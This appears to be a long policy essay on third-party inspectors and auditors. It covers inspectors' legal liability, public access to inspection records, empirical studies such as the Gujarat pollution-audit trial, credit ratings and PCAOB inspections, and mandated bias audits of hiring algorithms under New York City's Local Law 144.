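A person hurt after a bad inspection usually has no contract with the inspector. A claim against the inspector therefore depends on whether the inspector owes a legal duty to people who didn't hire it.

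Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had PIP implants removed in 2012, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. The European Court of Justice accepted in 2017 that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but held that the directive did not give patients a right to damages and left the conditions for liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected her claim that June because the lower courts had found no warning sign that should have made TÜV Rheinland look further. In a 2020 case about the same implants, the German court held that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages, since the rules it applies are meant to protect them.

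French courts also disagreed with one another. A commercial court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2013, an appeals court reversed that in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found negligence in May 2021. All these courts considered the same series of visits to the same factory, so we can't judge the quality of the inspections from the differing outcomes.

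English law has been less generous to victims. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor for a classification society, a private body that certifies ships for their owners, first asked for permanent repairs to a ship's cracked hull and then accepted temporary ones. The ship sank about a week later. The law capped what the shipowner had to pay, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty of care. According to the leading judgment, such societies work for the general welfare, and liability might make them defensive and reluctant to survey the ships that most need it.

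American courts are more open to claims for physical injury. Under a widely used rule, someone who takes on work that protects others must do it with reasonable care if one of three conditions holds: carelessness would increase the danger, the person has taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victims, or the victim or the client relied on the work. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware allowed a claim to proceed against Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and listed a fire extinguisher that exploded and injured a man.

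Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the credit-rating agencies that grade those bonds. When investors or issuers sue over a bad rating, the agencies argue, as building inspectors cannot, that a rating is an opinion on a public matter, protected as free speech. If a court agrees, the claimant must show that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which is much harder than showing carelessness. A federal appeals court applied that standard in *Compuware v. Moody's* (2007). In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a New York judge refused to apply it to ratings that only a select group of investors had received.

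California's public pension fund got further than most investors in suing credit rating agencies. A state appeals court let its negligence claim proceed in 2014, and Standard & Poor's later settled for $125 million and Moody's for $130 million. The settlements suggest that the agencies took the risk of losing seriously, but no court decided whether they had been negligent.

### When the government gave the orders

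A government contractor can also argue that it was only following instructions. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), a company had built dikes on the Missouri River for the federal government, and the work washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable for carrying out the government's lawful instructions. This protection does not apply if the contractor exceeded its instructions or the government had no authority to give them.

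Detainees at an immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, sued GEO Group, which runs it. They said that GEO had made them clean without pay under threat of solitary confinement, and had paid others $1 a day for work. The claims cover about 60,000 people (Atkinson, 2026, *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*). GEO relied on *Yearsley* in its defence and lost on this point before trial. It wanted to appeal immediately, but the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it had to wait. *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal* (Mann) explains that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence against liability, not immunity from trial.

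The difference matters for accountability because a contractor with immunity never has to explain its conduct in court, while one with a defence must produce documents and witnesses even if it eventually wins. The federal government sided with the detainees, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*. The ruling did not decide whether GEO had broken the law.

Contractors that supply equipment have a related defence. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose after a Marine pilot drowned because he could not open the escape hatch of a crashed helicopter. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a military design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Courts disagree on whether this defence covers services.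 A contractor that follows government direction has a stronger case than one that uses its own judgement, according to *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*.

These defences give less protection to an inspection firm that uses its own judgement, as a good inspector must, than to one that only works through the agency's checklist and can say that it followed orders. *Boyle*'s third condition is more helpful, because a contractor loses the defence if it does not disclose a danger it knows about.

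Victims may also fail if they sue the agency. Federal law lets people sue the US government for negligence but exempts decisions that involve policy discretion. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), an airline and victims' families sued over a fire on a Boeing 707 that killed more than 120 people. They blamed the officials who had certified the aircraft, who made spot checks but left most of the checking to the manufacturer. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because how far to rely on the manufacturer was a policy choice. *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited the exemption. An infant had caught polio from a vaccine, and the family said that officials had licensed it without safety data that the rules required. The court let that claim proceed because officials have no discretion to break a mandatory rule.

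The government is not generally liable for its contractors' negligence either. In *Logue v. United States* (1973), a federal prisoner killed himself in a county jail that was holding him under a federal contract, and the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government was not liable for negligence by the jail's staff. Delegation can therefore protect an agency from liability both for the choice to delegate, which counts as policy, and for the contractor's negligence.

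### Can the public read the findings?

The US Freedom of Information Act covers records of federal agencies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a study of diabetes drugs that had linked one treatment to deaths from heart disease. The government had paid for the study and had a right to obtain the data. The Supreme Court held that the data were still not agency records, because the grant did not turn the researchers into an agency and the government had never used its right to obtain the data. In dissent, Justice Brennan warned that agencies' reliance on outside grantees would put important information one step further from voters.

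An agency can therefore keep an inspector's full report from the public by asking only for the certificate. The simplest remedy is a contract clause that requires the inspector to deliver the report and its working papers to the agency, where they become agency records. ICE received its contractor's inspection reports, and advocates used the Act to obtain many of them.

Records that reach the government may still not become public. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that agencies may withhold commercial information that a business keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Congress can also forbid disclosure. CMS proposed in 2017 to make hospital accreditors publish their inspection reports, but withdrew the proposal because a statute bars the Department of Health and Human Services from disclosing most of them.

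Statutes can widen access too. A 1998 law gives the public access to some data from federally funded research when an agency relies on the published findings to make binding rules. Florida applies its public records law to contractors acting on an agency's behalf, and the British act covers information that someone else holds for a public authority. These laws apply more clearly to contractors than to auditors hired by the firms they audit, who may reasonably say that they hold their files for the client.

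### A claim with nobody to pay it

In the earlier invented example, a paint factory's inspector noticed a broken fan, accepted a promise to repair it and issued a certificate. Suppose the fumes injured twelve neighbours, each with losses of $500,000, instead of the factory's workers, who would normally have workers' compensation.

One of them, a teacher, first sues the labour agency. The law required the agency to have every factory inspected each year, and the agency did so. Letting factories hire approved inspectors was a policy choice, so a court following *Varig* would dismiss the claim.

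The teacher then sues the inspection firm, which points out that its contract was with the factory and that she can't have relied on an inspection she had never heard of. She could argue that the factory left the fan alone because it relied on the certificate, but the manager already knew the fan was broken, and the inspection did not make the fumes worse. Her best evidence would be the inspector's report, which shows that he also knew the fan was broken. The agency never received the report, so she can't get it through a freedom-of-information request. A court could order the firm to produce it, but usually only after her claim has survived a motion to dismiss, and without the report she may not know enough to write a convincing claim.

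The factory is clearly liable, but it is bankrupt and its insurance excludes pollution. After the bank takes what it is owed, $300,000 remains for claims of $6 million, so the teacher receives $25,000, or 5% of the claim.

The insolvency is realistic, since PIP went into liquidation in 2010 and Jensen Farms filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Another court could have decided the rest differently, as the judges in the implant cases disagreed on similar questions. Small changes in the law would also have helped her. If the inspector had been required to file his report with the agency, she could have requested it before suing. A statutory duty to neighbours, backed by compulsory insurance, would have given her a defendant able to pay.

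### When liability drives auditors away

The usual objection to such a duty is that auditors would stop offering audits. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, made a famous version of this argument in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender had relied on accounts that an accounting firm had carelessly certified. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He rejected the negligence claim but left open a fraud claim.

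If an inspection firm charges $4,000 per audit and one audit in a thousand leads to a $6 million judgment, the expected liability is $6,000 per audit. The firm must raise its fee to about $10,000 or stop auditing. The higher fee might reflect the harm that bad audits cause other people. But judges and juries decide with hindsight, so careful firms will sometimes have to pay too. Those firms may then avoid the most dangerous factories, where inspection is most useful.

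In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had shielded credit rating agencies from liability as experts when issuers included ratings in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies immediately refused to let issuers include their ratings. Securities rules required ratings in the documents for some bonds backed by loans, so the refusal threatened to halt that market. Within days, the Securities and Exchange Commission told Ford's finance arm that it could leave the ratings out, and it later extended that relief indefinitely.

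The credit rating agencies kept rating bonds despite the liability. They withdrew only from uses of their ratings that exposed them to it, and the regulator gave way because the market had come to depend on a few firms.

Legislators can limit auditors' liability without abolishing it. A cap of $1 million per audit would reduce the expected cost in the example from $6,000 to $1,000. In 2013, the European Union made rating agencies liable to investors for certain breaches of its rules, but only if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent. This standard protects honest auditors from being judged in hindsight, but it can also protect auditors who avoid looking for problems.

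## Statistical studies and experiments on who picks and pays the checker

Economists have compared large numbers of checks that differ in who chose or paid the checker, and in one trial they assigned that difference at random. These comparisons come close to repeating a manufacturer's inspections with a company it did not choose. A court can't do that, though it can decide whether an inspection company owes a patient damages.

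### A trial at 473 factories

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a state regulator in western India, is responsible for about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1995, farmers took the state government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The High Court then ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside audit every year, on top of the board's own inspections.

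The plants hired and paid their auditors, but the court set some limits. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

These safeguards achieved little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use. Industry even asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up.

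With the board's help, the researchers tested a different system in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants, 240 carried on as before and 233 came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 233 an auditor it had to use. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced backchecks, repeating a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

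In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

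### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, from their boiler chimneys. The backchecks showed that 59 per cent did.

Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The true readings were far more scattered, and some were much lower than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that, even when a chimney was clean, writing down a number that narrowly passed was cheaper than measuring properly.

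| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Amount by which reported compliance exceeded true compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row is the most important. Under the old system, about 56 per cent of backcheck readings met the limits, while auditors reported that about 84 per cent did. If every error favoured the plant, roughly one in three reported passes was false. Under the new system, about one in twelve was false. False reporting became much less common but did not end, since auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

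Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the plants under the new rules, which suggests that the new system did more than attract more honest auditors. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the backcheck from the same firm's reading, finds a difference in the same direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

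### What the plants emitted

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The small drop in air pollution could have been due to chance, as could the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings that met the limits.

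A few very dirty plants strongly affect these averages. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were genuine, including the plants' past violations, but the evidence on emissions is still weaker than the evidence on reporting.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, reports a 28 per cent cut in "air and water pollutants". The original paper does not support that claim for air pollutants.

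The fall in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board punished them most. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the board's inspectors found pollution above the limit but less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in less than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent when pollution was above ten times the limit.

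The same four economists roughly doubled the board's own inspections at randomly chosen plants in a second Gujarat experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). Compliance rose only slightly, even though public employees did the checking. In both experiments, the effect on pollution depended on what the board did with the information.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new audit system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They describe these figures as far from definitive. The old system was unusually bad, so a similar reform would probably achieve less where auditors already take most of their readings.

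### Four changes at once

The new system combined random assignment, a central fund, fixed fees and backchecks, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Testing each part separately would have needed many more plants.

Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts of the reform would work alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can pick someone lenient. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe, or keep the fee and invent the readings, if nobody checks the work. With backchecks alone, an auditor known for leniency still attracts clients. The earlier worked example also supports these doubts.

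The trial gives some clues about the effects of its separate parts. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The timing is consistent with an effect of the bonuses, but no randomly chosen group went without them that year, so something else could have caused the jump. Backchecks also seem to have improved accuracy. Near the end of the trial, auditors who had recently had a client backchecked under the old system became more accurate at other plants under that system, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too.

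Other experiments suggest that backchecks matter. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 per cent reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Higher pay seems to do little without the threat of an audit. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

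### What became of the reform

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012, but the board needed the High Court's permission to change a system that the court had created, which it received in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them. The plants still pay the auditors, but the price is fixed.

J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be double-checked. Four years later, the on-site backchecks had not begun. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, found in 2019 that officials were still reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. The officials did not explain the delay, and 3ie suggested that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might be responsible.

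The statewide system therefore lacks the part that would show whether it works. Auditors no longer need to please a plant to be hired, but they again have little reason to take every reading. The 80 per cent fall in false passes came from the full package, so we can't assume that Gujarat has kept that reduction.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but made no changes. As of 2019, their rules required plants only to certify their own compliance once a year.

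India's national government issued the Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules require random assignment of auditors and bar them from auditing projects in which they have a financial, family or professional interest. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the scheme will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in the division of authority.

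The environment ministry has delegated supervision of these auditors to the National Productivity Council, which will certify, monitor and discipline them. According to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*, the council sits under the government department that promotes industry, and the commerce minister is its president. Random assignment removes the plant's influence over the choice of auditor, but the council that supervises the auditors has its own interest in industrial growth.

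### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Researchers could therefore compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds during the four years when issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

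Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain this, since it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

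S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect from a conflict of interest. The comparison doesn't show that the later ratings were less accurate, though, because S&P might have been too strict before 1974.

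### The mortgage ratings of 2008

The same payment system had much worse results when agencies rated securities backed by home loans. A few banks created most of these securities, so each was a large repeat customer. A bank could also show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its highest rating to thirty mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that received this rating that year. The commission called the three big rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

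The downgrades alone don't prove that fees influenced the ratings. The agencies' models greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and an honest analyst could have made that mistake. Duflo and colleagues cite better evidence from John Griffin and Dragon Tang, who studied a single agency. Its surveillance staff, who monitored securities after issue, judged them more accurately than the ratings staff did, who were closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so a shared mistake about house prices can't explain the gap.

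In 2010, the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to such securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. In the final law, Congress replaced this plan with a study and left the next step to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up the board.

Some analysts still prefer payment by issuers. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that issuer payment gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or by the government. It points out that even in the mortgage markets of 2008 and 2009, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That shows that the agencies could rank securities by risk, but they could still have rated them all too high. This matters because investors who bought top-rated bonds were relying on the grade to mean that a default was very unlikely.

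The think tank is right that other payers have interests too. An investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating. In an experiment in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants tended to give companies ratings that suited their client's investment, although less so when the company had sophisticated investors. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

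A rating agency's owners can also influence its ratings. After Moody's became a listed company in 2000, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 per cent of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two investors had important holdings more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the holding, and changing who pays the fee would not have reduced it.

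### More competition, easier tests

A firm that can choose among many checkers is more likely to find a lenient one. Fitch, the third-largest rating agency, expanded quickly from the mid-1990s, but faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared these industries in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* and found that where Fitch gained more market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

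When Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) accounted for lasting differences between industries, however, they found no sign that competition had inflated ratings. Competition sometimes seems to make checking stricter. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012) found that when S&P began rating insurance companies, a business A.M. Best had dominated, it required stronger finances than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. Strong insurers had a reason to want the stricter rating because it could set them apart from weak ones.

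Car owners who need an emissions certificate have little reason to want a strict test. In New York State, private garages carry out the tests and the state restricts the price, so garages have to compete in other ways. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, so their owners could see that strict testing loses business.

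The researchers had no backchecks, so they could not say which individual passes were false. But two of them, Lamar Pierce and Jason Snyder, had earlier found that inspectors who worked at more than one garage changed their pass rates to match each garage's usual rate. These inspectors, like the audit firms in Gujarat that worked under two systems, judged differently when their employer's incentives changed.

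### Factory audits and accredited hospitals

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe conditions at their suppliers' factories. Either the brand or the supplier may pay for the audit. In *Monitoring global supply chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

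Audit teams also reported fewer violations when one member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when every member was a man. The finding on repeat visits supports rotating auditors, and the finding on training suggests that even an independent auditor can do the job badly.

These comparisons are between different factories, and nobody assigned the payer at random. Suppliers who pay for their own audits might run better factories, and a factory might improve between visits. The researchers adjusted for many differences, but without backchecks they could not compare the reports with actual conditions in the factories. This evidence is therefore weaker than Gujarat's, although it covers many more countries.

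American hospitals allow a more direct comparison of private and public checkers, because some pay an accreditor and state agencies inspect the others. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Miranda Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared outcomes for about 4.2 million Medicare patients at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 state-inspected ones.

Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at state-inspected ones. This difference was not statistically significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Death rates after surgery were 2.4 per cent at both. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4 per cent against 23.2 per cent), but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

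The study gives little support to claims that accreditation improves care, but it doesn't show that accreditors are lenient either. Deaths depend on much besides inspections, and state-inspected hospitals tend to be smaller and more rural. The accreditors and the state agencies could also be equally good or bad at finding problems. GAO's comparison of two inspections at the same hospital is a better test of how well they find them.

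### Public inspection of private auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges choose and pay the accounting firms that audit their books. Congress kept this arrangement after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but assigned a nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the firms. Listed companies and brokers must pay fees that fund most of the board's work, so an accounting firm can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

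Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect accounting firms in their countries, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) used this to compare firms that faced possible inspection with firms that did not. Firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

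Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) used another difference in timing, since inspections reached different accounting firms and clients at different dates. After inspections began, share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses, probably because investors trusted the figures more. Neither study could check a company's accounts as directly as a backcheck measures soot, but both suggest that public inspection can improve private auditing while clients still choose and pay the auditors.

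PCAOB inspectors still find many bad audits. The table gives the share of inspected audits in which the accounting firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

| Year of inspection | Audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

The deficiency rate for the four largest firms was lower and fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so these figures overstate the rate across all audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, the rates are high for a profession that the government has inspected for two decades.

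Inspection also works less well if the firms know what the inspectors will look at, which is why the teams from engineering colleges in Gujarat arrived unannounced. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Its auditors went back over some of those audits before the inspections. In 2019, the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

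In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. That July, the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the Commission's new chair, Paul Atkins. In January 2026, the Commission appointed a new chair and three other new members to the board. The board's 2026 budget was about 9 per cent lower than the previous year's.

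The board still inspects, so it is too early to say whether these changes have weakened it. But they show a practical weakness of public backchecks. The studies measured the effect of these checks when accounting firms expected inspections to continue, and a legislature or supervising agency can quickly change that expectation.

### Can better auditors save carbon offsets?

A carbon offset is a credit for reducing emissions somewhere else, for example by protecting a forest that its owner would otherwise have cut down. Companies buy these credits to make up for their own emissions. The developer of an offset project usually chooses and pays an auditor to confirm that the reduction is real.

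Benedict Probst and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of carbon projects that auditors had approved and that had received credits for about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of those credits represented real emission reductions.

In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese respond to reformers' frequent proposals for stricter standards and more auditing. They write that research from many fields shows that auditors tend to favor whoever selects and pays them, and that buyers should not expect offset auditors to be different. They argue that more auditing under the same arrangement would make the credits look more reliable without making them more reliable.

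The evidence from Gujarat and the bond market gives good support to their argument about incentives, but better incentives can't solve the problem of measuring an offset's benefit. An auditor can measure the soot from a chimney, but a forest project's benefit depends on how many trees its owner would have felled without the money, which nobody can observe. A randomly assigned, publicly paid auditor would have less reason to accept a generous estimate, but a second auditor sent to backcheck the first would also have to rely on an estimate.

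### How strong is the evidence for each remedy?

The table lists the full Gujarat package separately from its parts because most proposals adopt only one or two parts. The last column gives a judgement about whether each remedy improves checking. Confidence is lower in every row for fields where a second checker can't measure the hazard reliably.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Size of effect | Confidence |
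|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fixed pay and backchecks together | Randomised trial in Gujarat, with accuracy bonuses in the second year | False passes fell by about 80%; average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations | High for reporting, moderate for pollution |
| Random assignment alone | No separate test; leniency among competing garages gives indirect support | Unknown | Low |
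| Payment by someone other than the audited firm, alone | Bond ratings in the 1970s; factory audits | Ratings about a fifth of a category lower when investors paid; more violations reported when brands paid | Moderate that it reduces leniency, low on how much |
| Backchecks alone | Auditors' response to backchecks in Gujarat; Indonesian road projects | About 8 percentage points less missing spending when an audit was certain | Moderate |
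| Bonuses for accuracy | Second year of the Gujarat trial | Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses began | Low to moderate |
| Rotation of auditors | Factory audits | Fewer violations reported by teams with a returning auditor | Low to moderate |
| Public inspection of privately paid auditors | Two studies of PCAOB inspections | More warnings about clients and a stronger market response to profits | Moderate |
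| State inspectors in place of private accreditors | Patient outcomes at 4,400 US hospitals | Little or no difference in deaths | Low that it would help |

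## Algorithm audits already required by law

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first mandatory audits in late 2024. Both laws make companies hire third-party auditors to examine algorithms, though neither covers general-purpose AI models. Researchers and public officials have had time to study how the audits have worked.

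A company can comply with an audit rule by publishing a worthless audit on time, and a regulator that only counts published audits will record a success. In New York, outsiders can't even tell how many employers comply. In Europe, nearly every platform does, and the dispute is over how good the audits are.

### What a New York bias audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employer, or the vendor that sells the software, chooses and pays the auditor. City rules exclude auditors who helped build or use the tool, or who have a financial stake in either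 company.

The auditor's main task is to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 500 men, a selection rate of 40 per cent, and 120 of 400 women, or 30 per cent. The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

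American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

A correctly calculated ratio can also mislead, because the rules let employers that use the same software pool their data. Suppose that at one employer the software advances 40 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. At the other employers it advances 360 of 900 men and 342 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 40 and 36.2 per cent, so every employer, including the first, can publish a reassuring ratio of about 0.91.

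If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent could have equal shares of men and women above the median and still interview hardly any women.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city also left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the omission.

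### Employers that publish nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3 per cent). These low rates may not be as bad as they look.

An employer needs an audit only if its software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this test and doesn't have to disclose its decision. An employer that has published no audit may have no such software, may treat the software's score as one factor among several, or may be breaking the law.

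The 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 6 per cent if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law.

Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may well have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also decide that the law didn't cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

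Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems were, and auditors would gain business from a broader law. Their complaint about access still matters, because an auditor can't calculate an impact ratio without records of who applied and who advanced.

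### The city's own checks

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. His staff called the city's hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, one caller was told to complain to the employer (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

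The Comptroller's staff then repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one. These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

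This backcheck was fairly damaging to the department. But the 17 problems were only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them, so nobody has established how many were real. The sample of 32 companies was also skewed, because it came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The department was therefore reviewing companies that had at least tried to comply and missing those that had published nothing.

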